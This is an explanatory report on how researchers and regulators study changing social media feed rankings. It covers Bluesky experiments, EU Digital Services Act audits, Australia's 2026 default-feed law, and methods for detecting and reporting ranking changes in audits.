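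Researchers can see the full pool of posts on Bluesky, so they can compare a feed with what people are posting, which auditors of X and TikTok cannot do. Brady and colleagues sampled about 100,000 posts a day from Bluesky's firehose, the public stream of all posts, and compared each feed with that sample. The chronological feed closely matched the overall mix, the engagement-based feed contained far more moral, emotional and partisan content, and the diversified feed fell in between.

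Even when researchers write the ranking rule themselves, it can have effects they didn't expect. The diversified feed promoted constructive posts but ended up with slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The team found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified. The frequent posters whom the diversified feed pushed down also wrote an unusually large share of the constructive posts.

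The feeds also influenced what people believed about others. Users of the engagement-based feed thought their own network was more hostile to the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable other people found toxic posts, though the university's two articles contradict each other on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement-based one.

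The experiment found no significant change in what users themselves liked, shared or posted, but this is weak evidence of no effect. For most types of content, the data rule out only decreases larger than about 50–70% and increases larger than about 100–175%, so the experiment would not have detected a one-third drop in how much moral content people shared.

### What this says about a commercial platform's ranking

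In an extension experiment, the control group sees the platform's normal feed, so the result shows how users would respond if the platform changed its feed in a particular way. It does not show whether the platform's ranking made users more hostile in the first place, because the platform's recommender chose the posts for both groups. Piccardi and colleagues argue that engagement-driven feeds are probably amplifying hostile posts already, since political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so X could be promoting political posts in general without favouring hostile ones.

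One result from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge concerns the platforms' own ranking. If a feed already maximizes the time people spend on a site, changing it should reduce that time. The five rules together cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's ranking that winter was apparently not maximizing the time these people spent on its desktop site, so X could have made its feed somewhat less divisive without reducing that time.

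The Bluesky experiment did not include a commercial ranking. A referee suggested adding a group that used Bluesky as usual, but the researchers feared they could not recruit enough people for a fourth group. Their engagement-based feed was meant to imitate X's and Meta's, and Brady said of the results that "these algorithms are doing exactly what critics have long argued". But the team used its own algorithm, which was much simpler than the formulas that X and Facebook have used. The experiment is good evidence that a simple engagement ranking amplifies outrage, but the 37% and 80% figures are not estimates for X or Facebook.

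Bluesky's users differ too. They lean left. The platform also shows a chronological feed by default, so people who post there have less reason than people on X to write for an engagement-based ranking. As in the extension experiments, only a small group switched feeds, so the results do not show how posters would adapt if everyone switched.

To measure the effect of X's own ranking, researchers still have to compare it with an alternative on X, as Gauthier and colleagues did in 2023. Nobody outside the company can rerun the 2023 ranking. Brady's team has published the code for its Bluesky experiment, so others can repeat it at the next presidential election, although with different posts.

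## Rules for a changing feed: EU audits and Australia's chronological-feed proposal

Brady's team could publish the code for its Bluesky feeds because it had written that code. Commercial platforms decide how much to reveal about their ranking unless a law compels them to reveal more. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, relies mainly on disclosure, risk assessments and audits. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a law that the government intends to use to let people choose their default feed.

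### What the DSA requires of the largest platforms

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Five DSA articles matter most for ranking.

| Article | What the platform must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender systems and why some matter more than others | At all times |
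| 34 | Assess the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and minors | At least yearly, and before deploying "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance | At least yearly |
| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling | At all times |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations of its algorithms, and give vetted researchers data for studying these risks | On request |

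Article 27 does not require a platform to publish its ranking weights. Facebook could have said that its feed reflects how people are likely to react to a post, and this would have stayed true while the weight of the "angry" reaction fell from 5 to zero. A platform must tell users about significant changes to its terms, so it would have to announce a new main parameter, but it can change a weight without telling anyone.

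Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A feed without profiling need not be chronological. For example, TikTok's non-personalised For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. TikTok still ranks these videos and can change how it does so.

Article 34 comes closest to regulating changes to the feed, but the platform initially decides which changes are critical. Some cutoff is unavoidable, because X, for example, could hardly write a formal risk assessment for every change. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X changes its ranking at least every 48 hours, which would mean more than 180 rounds of changes a year. However, a new ranking weight may not count as a "functionality", even if it changes the feed more than a new button does. Platforms may also misjudge which changes matter, because reach can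 drop sharply once a filter passes some threshold.

### What an auditor could establish about TikTok

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all covering August 2023 to June 2024. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited the other three. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers and repeat some procedures themselves.

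The DSA requires platforms that offer several ranking options to let users switch between them at any time. The auditors tested this in different ways:

| Platform | What the auditor checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Recommendations before and after changing the options | The options influenced the recommendations |
| Facebook and Instagram | Whether the options were available and easy to reach | They were |
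| TikTok | Whether the options had worked throughout the audit period | KPMG could not tell |

KPMG, TikTok's auditor, wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to the platform's recommenders. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG had asked a harder question than EY, YouTube's auditor, so the results aren't evidence that TikTok's controls worked less well than YouTube's. They also give the next auditor a reason to ask an easier question.

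KPMG's report is dated 9 September 2024, more than two months after the period it covered ended. Any change TikTok made in July or August was left for the next yearly audit.

### Are yearly audits the wrong tool?

Solarova and colleagues argue that the auditors' methods come from financial reporting and IT, where a control that works today normally still works tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommender keeps learning from new data, so it could pass a check and stop complying a few weeks later. They say this limitation is structural, so better training or standards for auditors could not remove it.

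KPMG complained that it lacked evidence of TikTok's changes, but such evidence could exist. Auditors of companies' IT controls routinely produce "type 2" reports, which cover whether controls worked over several months and not only on one day. If TikTok had given KPMG a complete record of its changes and the results of its tests, KPMG could have checked samples from different dates. Retraining is harder to audit, because a record of code changes does not show what a model has learned since.

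The study also covers only the public versions of the reports. Solarova and colleagues criticise EY for giving no accuracy figures to support its finding that YouTube correctly separates minors from adults, but they acknowledge that detailed procedures may be in confidential annexes. They have stronger grounds for doubting the platforms' own explanations, citing a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

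They propose supplementing traditional audits with long-running sock-puppet audits, which they call algorithmic auditing. In their example, automated accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and as 18- to 25-year-olds use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor then counts how many advertisements match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

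This decision rule would find a platform guilty even if it profiled nobody, because both groups would see about the same share of matching advertisements. The result also depends on the size of the audit. If 6 of 100 advertisements match for minors and 12 of 100 for adults, the difference is not statistically significant, so the platform fails. At the same rates in samples of 1,000, the difference is significant and the platform passes. A better test would compare the share of matching advertisements that minors see with the share expected by chance.

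Some of the same researchers tried the method on TikTok in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). They followed three pairs of minor and adult accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. They found no sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements, which it is paid to show, to minors' interests. But other promotional videos, such as influencers' paid partnerships, matched those interests closely, and the DSA's definition of advertising doesn't cover them. An auditor checking only TikTok's advertising settings would probably have missed this.

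The same paper argues that a single inspection cannot establish that such a system is compliant. This limit also applies to its own reassuring result on formal advertisements, which covers ten days of TikTok. Repeating the audit every month would help, but *Beyond the Checkbox* acknowledges that such audits are technically demanding, use artificial behaviour and are hard to replicate. Both papers come largely from KInIT, which lost many of its accounts to bans when it repeated the old TikTok audits. A platform that can recognise an auditor's bots could also show them a more compliant feed than it shows everyone else.

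### Cost, trade secrets and manipulation

The largest platforms can afford a yearly audit, but constant auditing would multiply the cost. To stay independent of the platforms, regulators and universities would have to pay to maintain the software themselves. Auditing more often would not make a firm independent if the platform still chooses and pays it.

Platforms also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The DSA partly accepts this. It lets platforms remove confidential information from published audit reports and ask the regulator to amend a researcher's data request if granting it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Platforms have good reason to keep some details from competitors, but less reason to keep them from auditors and regulators, who have duties of confidentiality.

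The third objection is that spammers and publishers would exploit the rules if they knew them. Even before the DSA, a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses exempted platforms from disclosing information that would let someone deceive consumers by manipulating search results. But platforms could help researchers at much less risk by publishing old settings after a delay, provided that they had really replaced them. Researchers with last year's feed data need the thresholds used then, and spammers need the current ones.

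### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 lets researchers ask a platform for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator. The European Commission's detailed rules for these internal requests took effect on 29 October 2025, and they list data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests as examples of what researchers may request. Researchers could use such records to learn when a platform changed its ranking and what the change did, which they can't learn from sock-puppet accounts.

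Even the route to public data has worked badly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their application procedures too burdensome for researchers. On 5 December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, for example by scraping (copying web pages automatically), and its application process created unnecessary barriers.

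The vetted route also has a limit for studying how feeds change, because a platform can object that it does not have the data. Vetting gives researchers access only to records that still exist, not to a model that the company deleted in 2023.

### A mandatory log of ranking changes

A dated log of algorithm changes would fill part of this gap, but the DSA does not require one. In Australia, B&T reported that a parliamentary inquiry into social media called for more transparency about changes to algorithms. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* from the inquiry includes mandatory data access for independent researchers and audits by regulators, but these would not require platforms to log each change.

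A useful log entry would include the start and end dates, the component that changed, its old and new settings, and the countries and share of users affected. Platforms could give auditors and regulators the full log immediately and later publish a shorter version that omits current spam thresholds and small A/B tests. KPMG could have used such a log to choose which dates to test.

A log would not capture the effects of retraining or of changes in the available content, so regulators would still need to measure regularly what users see. They would also need a way to check that the log is complete, because it would otherwise be hard to catch a platform that left out an embarrassing change.

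### Australia's law on default feeds

Australia's Parliament passed the country's plan, the Digital Duty of Care legislation, on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). A deal with the Greens raised the maximum penalty from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue. The US ambassador objected that the law would burden American companies disproportionately and push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

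GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) reports that the vote established the legal framework and that the communications minister announced a 12-month transition. The duty should therefore apply from around the end of 2027.

Under the plan described in the Prime Minister of Australia's September press release, *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed with personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The release does not specify what happens to people who ignore the notification. That could matter a great deal, since about three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 X experiment had been using the default feed.

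The government also didn't promise that posts would appear newest first. Many people call the second option chronological, but a platform could apparently still rank the posts from accounts a user follows. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), leaves this unresolved. It defines a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information associated with a user's account. That information includes the list of accounts the user follows, so even a plain chronological feed of those accounts seems to fit the definition.

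Under the draft, the minister would specify which services must offer which "user empowerment tools". The government revised the bill in October to reduce the minister's powers, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers* (2026). But the minister's powers over these tools were still an issue in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report on the bill. Researchers can't know exactly which two feeds Australians will choose between until the detailed rules exist.

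The draft also took a broader approach to change than the DSA does.

| | DSA | Australian draft of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment outside the yearly cycle | Before new functionalities likely to have a critical impact | Before any change that could introduce new or additional risks |
| How long platforms keep assessments | At least 3 years | At least 6 years |
| Feed choice | An option without profiling | Tools specified by the minister |

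Read literally, the Australian wording could cover many of the changes that X makes every two days. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, describes the enacted law more narrowly, as requiring yearly written assessments and the flagging of major design changes that create new harms.

### Instagram's 50% figure

Two days after the government released the draft, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian reporters that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction drops sharply because posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replied that legislators see engagement and time on the platform as the harm, so the drop Mosseri warned about is what they want. She took the point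 about brands more seriously, but noted that Instagram's ranked feed had rewarded professional accounts for posting so often.

Constantin doesn't address the claim about satisfaction, which would matter to users even if Instagram's revenue doesn't. The reply also overstates what the draft treats as harmful. For adults, the draft's duty concerns seriously harmful material and conduct, and its rules on features such as endless feeds protect children.

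Mosseri's figure is hard to use as evidence, however. "As much as" refers to the largest fall, not the average, and the reported remarks don't include the date of the test, its length or which actions counted as engagement. If Instagram moved people to a chronological feed at random, their reactions may differ from those of Australians who choose one.

The effect on the whole platform would also depend on how many people switch. In the 2023 experiment, 24% of users used X's unranked feed. If the same share switched and each engaged half as much, total engagement would fall by 0.24 × 50% = 12%, assuming they had been as active as everyone else.

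Time spent does not always fall when ranking is removed, although Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement always does (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Time spent fell in the 2020 experiment but rose in Facebook's own 2018 test. Neither result can show what will happen on Instagram in 2027.

### What past experiments can support

The evidence needed to justify the rule depends on its purpose. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the plan was "about giving people control". On those grounds, the government needs to show that people want the choice and that the setting does what it promises, but not that ranking polarizes anyone. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the draft's duty was also unlikely to extend to risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the DSA. Most of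 the political findings from Facebook and X therefore have little bearing on the law's stated aims.

Past experiments provide only modest support for the claim that the rule will reduce harm. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 had less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and leaving X's ranked feed in 2023 had no measurable political effect. These results cannot show how large the harms or benefits would be in Australia, where platforms may offer a different alternative and many people may switch at once.

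### Could researchers study a staged introduction?

If platforms sent the notifications in random order, researchers could compare people who had received one with people who were still waiting. For example, a platform could notify a randomly chosen quarter of its Australian users each month for four months, which would allow this comparison until the last month.

Many people would keep the ranked feed, so the difference between the groups would understate the effect on those who switched. Researchers could correct for this with

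effect on switchers = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in share using the unranked feed

If notified users averaged 38 minutes a day and waiting users 40, and 25% of notified users used the unranked feed compared with 5% of waiting users, the estimated effect of switching to the unranked feed would be −2 ÷ 0.20 = −10 minutes a day. This assumes the notification affects people only by changing their feed, but a message about algorithms might also make some people cut down without switching.

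If the notification changes the feed of only one person in five, a study needs about 25 times as many participants as one that switches everybody's feed, because the average effect is one-fifth as large and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Platforms have enough Australian users to study time spent this way, but surveying that many people about their attitudes would be expensive.

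Researchers could also compare new users with existing ones, since the government wants platforms to notify both. The X experiment suggests that ranking has lasting effects because people follow the accounts it shows them. If so, the choice should affect people more if they have never used a ranked feed. Those people would be few and mostly young, because Australia bars under-16s from social media.

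A staged introduction would tell researchers much less about how publishers adapt, because publishers would write for the whole country from the start. Once everyone had received the notification, no comparison group would remain. New Zealand could serve as a rough substitute, though its news and politics differ from Australia's.

The September draft allowed the minister to specify services and tools "by reference to any matter". That wording might have been broad enough to permit a random order, and the 12-month transition leaves time to plan one. Researchers would also need records of who received the notification and when. If the platforms do not volunteer those records, researchers may have a legal way to get them, because the bill that reached the Senate included data access schemes and rules on sock-puppet identities.

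## How to design and report a study when the ranking may change

Researchers can rarely count on a platform to tell them when it changes its ranking, so they have to plan for changes during a study. A good design can keep such a change from biasing a comparison, or at least make the change detectable afterwards.

### Saying what the study measures

Studies are often too vague about which system they examined. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) summarises guidelines for studies under the DSA. Under these guidelines, researchers should specify the outcome, the treatment, the baseline for comparison, and the likely sources of confounding and noise before they collect data. A team studying a feed should also specify the country, the first and last day of collection, and whether its accounts used the app or the website. It should describe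 the baseline in full, because "without the algorithm" could mean several different feeds.

These details stop readers from applying a result to the wrong feed, but they don't address changes the team never learns of. Where a platform publishes its code, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) recommends using sock-puppet audits alongside it to confirm which parts are active.

### Running the comparison groups side by side

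If a study runs its comparison groups at the same time, a ranking change that reaches both at once cannot be mistaken for a difference between them. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used this design on X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They invented 14 people, each with a fixed background and set of political views, and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model playing the person decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The team randomly assigned the accounts to a baseline profile or to one with a different age, gender or location. All 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024.

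Random assignment also spreads X's own A/B tests across the groups, though small groups can still end up uneven. The study split 80 accounts among four invented people, or about 20 accounts each. If X were testing a new ranking on 10% of accounts, a group of 20 would have a 12% chance of including no test accounts and a 13% chance of including four or more.

Each account also read both of X's feeds. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. That result is an average over 24 days, so it would blend two systems if X changed its ranking partway through. The agents could also follow authors they came across, so the ranked feed may have influenced what later appeared in the chronological one. Running groups simultaneously also cannot ensure that a result still holds after the ranking changes. The paper came out 19 months after data collection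 ended, and by then X had rebuilt its ranking.

### Staggering entry and keeping a fixed panel

Feeds change as a platform learns about a user, even if the ranking system stays the same. Srba (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, defines personalisation drift as a gradual change in the proportion of videos of a certain kind in a user's feed. A team that opens all its accounts in March and finds more football videos in April cannot tell this drift from a change to the platform. It can if it opens some of the accounts later. In this invented example, the figures are football's share of the feed:

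| | First week of March | First week of April |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened in March | 10% | 18% |
| Accounts opened in April | – | 13% |

New accounts in April saw 3 points more football than new accounts in March, so 3 of the 8 points are associated with the date. Within April, month-old accounts saw 5 points more than new ones, so the other 5 are associated with the accounts' history. This split assumes that the platform treats April sign-ups as it treated March ones. If it changed its sign-up questions in late March, the accounts' start dates would be a third reason for the differences. Adding more start dates would not fully separate the three explanations, because an account's age is always the current date minus its start date.

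The March accounts are a small version of a fixed panel, a set of test accounts that keep the same habits throughout a study. Since their behaviour doesn't change, a sudden change in what they see must come from the platform or from the posts available. Solarova and colleagues add that automated accounts running for weeks or months could reveal whether a platform complies with a rule only briefly or only for some users. But a panel cannot show whether the ranking or the supply of posts changed, and it shrinks whenever the platform bans an account.

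*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from computers in Kyrgyzstan, by contrast used each sock puppet only once, so that nothing carried over between runs. Single-use accounts are better for measuring what a newcomer sees, but they cannot show how a change affects people with years of history, who make up most of a mature platform's users. A long study probably needs both single-use and long-lived accounts.

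### Saving the inventory as well as the feed

To distinguish a change in ranking from a change in the supply of posts, researchers need a record of what the platform could have shown, and they should save it at the time because posts disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used sock puppets to collect TikTok posts from July to November 2024, then searched for the same posts in the platform's research tool between March and June 2025. By then, users had deleted some posts, moderators had removed others, and some accounts had changed their visibility. The paper's figures for the tool's coverage therefore don't separate posts the tool never offered from posts that were no longer available.

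Nobody outside X can list its full inventory of posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes how Piccardi's team instead used a pool of posts that X had recommended to other participants in the past 24 hours. This was enough for the experiment but would be a poor record of inventory, since X's recommender had already chosen every post in the pool. If X began to suppress a topic, the topic would fade from both the pool and the feeds, so comparing them would barely reveal the change. A better sample would consist of new posts from a fixed list of accounts, whether or not X recommended them.

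### Splitting a change between inventory and ranking

Suppose a topic fills 30% of recommendations in March and 20% in September. Over the same months, its share of the inventory falls from 25% to 20%. The simplest way to describe what ranking does is a ratio:

feed share = ratio × inventory share

| | Inventory share | Ratio | Feed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| September's inventory with March's ratio | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
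| September | 20% | 1.0 | 20% |

The middle row shows a hypothetical feed in which only the inventory changed. By this calculation, inventory accounts for 6 of the 10 points and ranking for the other 4.

The split depends on the order of calculation, though. If the ratio changes first, the feed share falls from 30% to 25%, and then to 20% as the inventory shrinks, so each cause accounts for 5 points. Neither order is more correct, and they differ by only one point, which arises because the inventory share and the ratio both fell (5 points × 0.2). A careful paper would report both splits, or their average of 5.5 points for the inventory and 4.5 for the ratio. The choice of measure also changes the split slightly. With odds in place of shares, changing the inventory first gives 5.7 and 4.3.

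The ratio can change even when the ranking stays the same, which is a bigger problem. On Bluesky, the same engagement rule amplified outrage about twice as much after the 2024 election as before it. The clean test would be to run September's posts through March's ranking system. Only the platform can do that, unless researchers wrote the ranking rule themselves.

Ranking can also alter the inventory. Suppose the platform demoted the topic in April, and some people stopped posting about it because they noticed their posts were reaching fewer readers. If this caused 3 of the 5 points by which the inventory share fell, then without the demotion the inventory share would have been 23% and the feed share 1.2 × 23% = 27.6%. Ranking would then be responsible for 7.6 of the 10 points instead of 4. You can't detect this effect from the table above, but dates can help. If the ratio fell in April and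 posting declined from June, this explanation is possible. If posting declined first, the demotion can't have started the decline.

### Estimating by period

If a platform changes its ranking during an experiment, as Facebook did with the control group's feed in 2020, the experiment measures an average of the effects before and after the change. Suppose a ranked feed raises hostility by 4 points for six weeks, the platform then demotes hostile posts, and the effect is zero for the next six weeks. The twelve-week average of 2 points describes neither version of the feed. Researchers could recover both effects by estimating them separately, provided that they know when the ranking changed and measured hostility more than once, not only in a survey at the end.

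Researchers who divide a study into periods should choose the dividing dates in advance, such as polling day, or take them from outside records. If they try many dates and keep the most striking, they will find an apparent change even in noise. Dividing the data also makes estimates less precise. If the observations are split equally among four periods, each period's estimate rests on a quarter of the data and its margin of error roughly doubles.

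What participants do in the first period also affects what they see in the second. Someone who followed twenty new accounts in week three still sees their posts in week nine, regardless of how posts are then ranked. Participants who join in week seven don't have that history, which is another reason to stagger entry.

### Repeating the study

In July 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of bots on TikTok had quickly ended up in "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). A repeat like this can show that a result no longer holds, but not whether TikTok changed in those five months, the two teams' bots behaved differently, or the available videos shifted.

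Repeating a study months later is easier to interpret if the researchers also repeat it soon after the first round, to learn how much the results vary when little has changed. A recent audit of language models did something similar. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One OpenAI model was still available under the same name a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and five weeks after that it was 0.38. The change over the year was about ten times the change over five weeks. This suggests that the model's preference had changed, but a single quick repeat gives only a rough estimate of noise. On Facchini's strictest test, the model's overall pattern of preferences had changed over the year,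 but no single preference had changed significantly. Studies of feeds need the same check, because even identical accounts on TikTok see different videos.

### Finding a change that nobody announced

A fixed panel or a long record of view counts may show a sudden break. One common way to date the break is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which is a running total of each day's value minus the series' average. If a post gets 10, 10, 10, 16, 16 and 16 views on six consecutive days, the average is 13 and the running total is −3, −6, −9, −6, −3 and 0. The total is furthest from zero after the third day, so the break lies between days three and four.

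Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for breaks in engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X between 1 January and 25 October 2024. They found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group, here other prominent political accounts, from the change in the group of interest. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

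| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth beyond theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

Much of the usually quoted 138% increase in views of Musk's posts was common to every account in the study. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports his extra gain as about 6.4 million views, but this figure also needs correcting because his posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than the others'. If every account's views had grown by 57%, the gap would have widened by 0.57 × 4.43 = 2.5 million views without any special treatment, which leaves about 3.9 million to explain.

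A change in ranking could explain them. But 13 July was also the day a gunman tried to assassinate Trump, and the Republican convention opened two days later. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without a change at X, Musk's views would have grown in step with everyone else's. That is hard to believe of a man who had just become part of the biggest news story in the country. The blogger behind Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* complained that the paper never mentions the shooting, and suggested that the day's events may simply have brought more activity from people who like Musk. (Graham and Andrejevic's article for general readers does mention it, as does a later piece by Graham.)

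The second half of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a simultaneous break in views, retweets and likes on 14 July. The researchers took this as a sign of a platform-wide alteration, but an attempt on a candidate's life would also raise all three. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 952,000 extra views, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. Pixel Envy notes that the two groups were also not well matched, because the Democrats were politicians and the Republicans were commentators plus Donald Trump Jr.

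Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to X's systems. A panel of test accounts that followed Musk and never reacted to anything would have narrowed down the possibilities. In a chronological feed, Musk's share of the posts shown depends on how often he and the other followed accounts post. If his share had jumped in the ranked feed but not in the chronological one, ranking would be the likely cause. Even then, X's engineers might have changed nothing, because a system that promotes popular posts will show more of Musk's posts when more people like them. Tracking accounts with no connection to politics would have been a useful second check. If the visibility of gardening posts had also shifted that weekend, a change at X would be a better explanation than the news.

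The lack of a sudden break in the data is only weak evidence that the ranking stayed the same. If a platform first gives a new ranking to 10% of users, the average shifts by only a tenth of the full effect, and steady retraining shifts it gradually.

### Effects on what people post

Even with these precautions, experiments on individuals miss how ranking changes what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from a ranked feed which messages spread and adjust their posts, gradually changing what everyone can read. Suppose that years of engagement ranking have made posts angrier. A participant moved to a chronological feed still reads those angrier posts, and so does the control group. Because both groups are exposed to them, comparing the groups shows only the effect of putting the same posts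 in a different order. Small effects on individuals could therefore coexist with a large effect on public debate, although Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect on public debate.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use an analogy to make a broader version of the argument. Engineers test whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they raise demand at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control group. In both cases the treatment and control groups have the same outcome, so the engineers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't matter.

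Some evidence of a supply effect comes from outside experiments. In a study cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Frimer and others found that incivility among US politicians rose by 23%, and attributed this partly to positive feedback for uncivil tweets. Such observational work is open to confounding, since American politics also grew harsher for other reasons.

An experiment could capture more of the effect by assigning whole communities to a feed, so that a participant's friends and family have the same one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media experiment that has done this, and the cost helps to explain why. People in one community resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

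1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per community and ρ measures how alike they are. With communities of 1,000 people and a ρ of only 0.01, the experiment needs about 11 times as many participants. Even then, it would miss what creators do if most of their audience lives outside the community. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine experiments with long-term observation and simulations, and to pay more attention to the people who post.

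They go further and call the flaws of the 2020 Facebook experiments "fundamental barriers to meaningful causal inference". That seems right for the question of whether Facebook polarized the country, but it is too harsh for the narrower question of how changing feed affects one person when everyone else keeps theirs. Australian users may soon face a similar choice.

### When audit evidence should expire

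New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of their automated hiring tools for up to a year. Facchini argues that a fixed term makes little sense when another company controls the model and can change it at any time. Within the year, providers had retired two of the four models from the first round of the startup audit, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was the OpenAI model whose preferences had shifted. Facchini calls a change in how a provider runs the same model "version drift" and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift".

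On this view, an audit result applies only to the dated version that was audited. Facchini proposes that every response identify the model that produced it, that providers be required to announce changes, and that each announcement trigger a new audit. Voluntary notice is a weak substitute for a requirement. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice although its own policy promised six.

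A finding that a bias exists can outlast estimates of its size. All 16 runs of the audit favoured founders from elite universities, so that bias seems common to language models generally, while its size and form seem to depend on the version. DeepSeek's older model favoured elite founders mostly by giving them more money, and its successor mostly by funding them more often, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias was fading. For feeds, the finding that engagement ranking tends to amplify outrage may likewise outlast any estimate of how much.

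Facchini's scheme would need several changes to work for feeds. An auditor can request a language model by name, but a feed has no public version number, and several versions may be running at once. Platforms would have to label each recommendation with the version and test group that produced it. The scheme would also need a threshold for new audits, because X says it changes its ranking every day or two. Regulators could require a new audit when a platform replaces a ranking model or adds a source of posts, or when measurements from a fixed panel fall outside their usual range.

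Facchini could send exactly the same text to a language model a year later, so any change in the pattern of answers had to come from the provider or from chance. The most important difference with feeds is that an auditor cannot give a feed the same posts and user history twice. A finding about a feed can therefore go out of date even if the ranking stays the same, for instance because an election has ended. Feed audits would need a maximum age as well as a trigger, which is the kind of fixed limit Facchini rejects for language models.

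Teams that use a language model to simulate test users or label posts can keep the model from changing during the study by running a downloaded copy on their own computers.

### A reporting checklist

A paper about a feed should state:

- the platform, the country, the account settings, and whether the accounts used the app or the website
- the first and last day of data collection
- what the comparison group saw, including any known changes to it
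- when each group of accounts or participants started, and how many dropped out or lost their accounts
- how the test accounts behaved, with the code and the exact version of any language model
- how the team sampled the inventory, and on what dates it saved the posts
- the results for each period, and who chose the dividing lines and when
- how much identical accounts, or a quick repeat, differed by chance
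- ranking changes and major news events during the study
- which events should prompt a repeat, and the date after which readers should no longer treat the result as current
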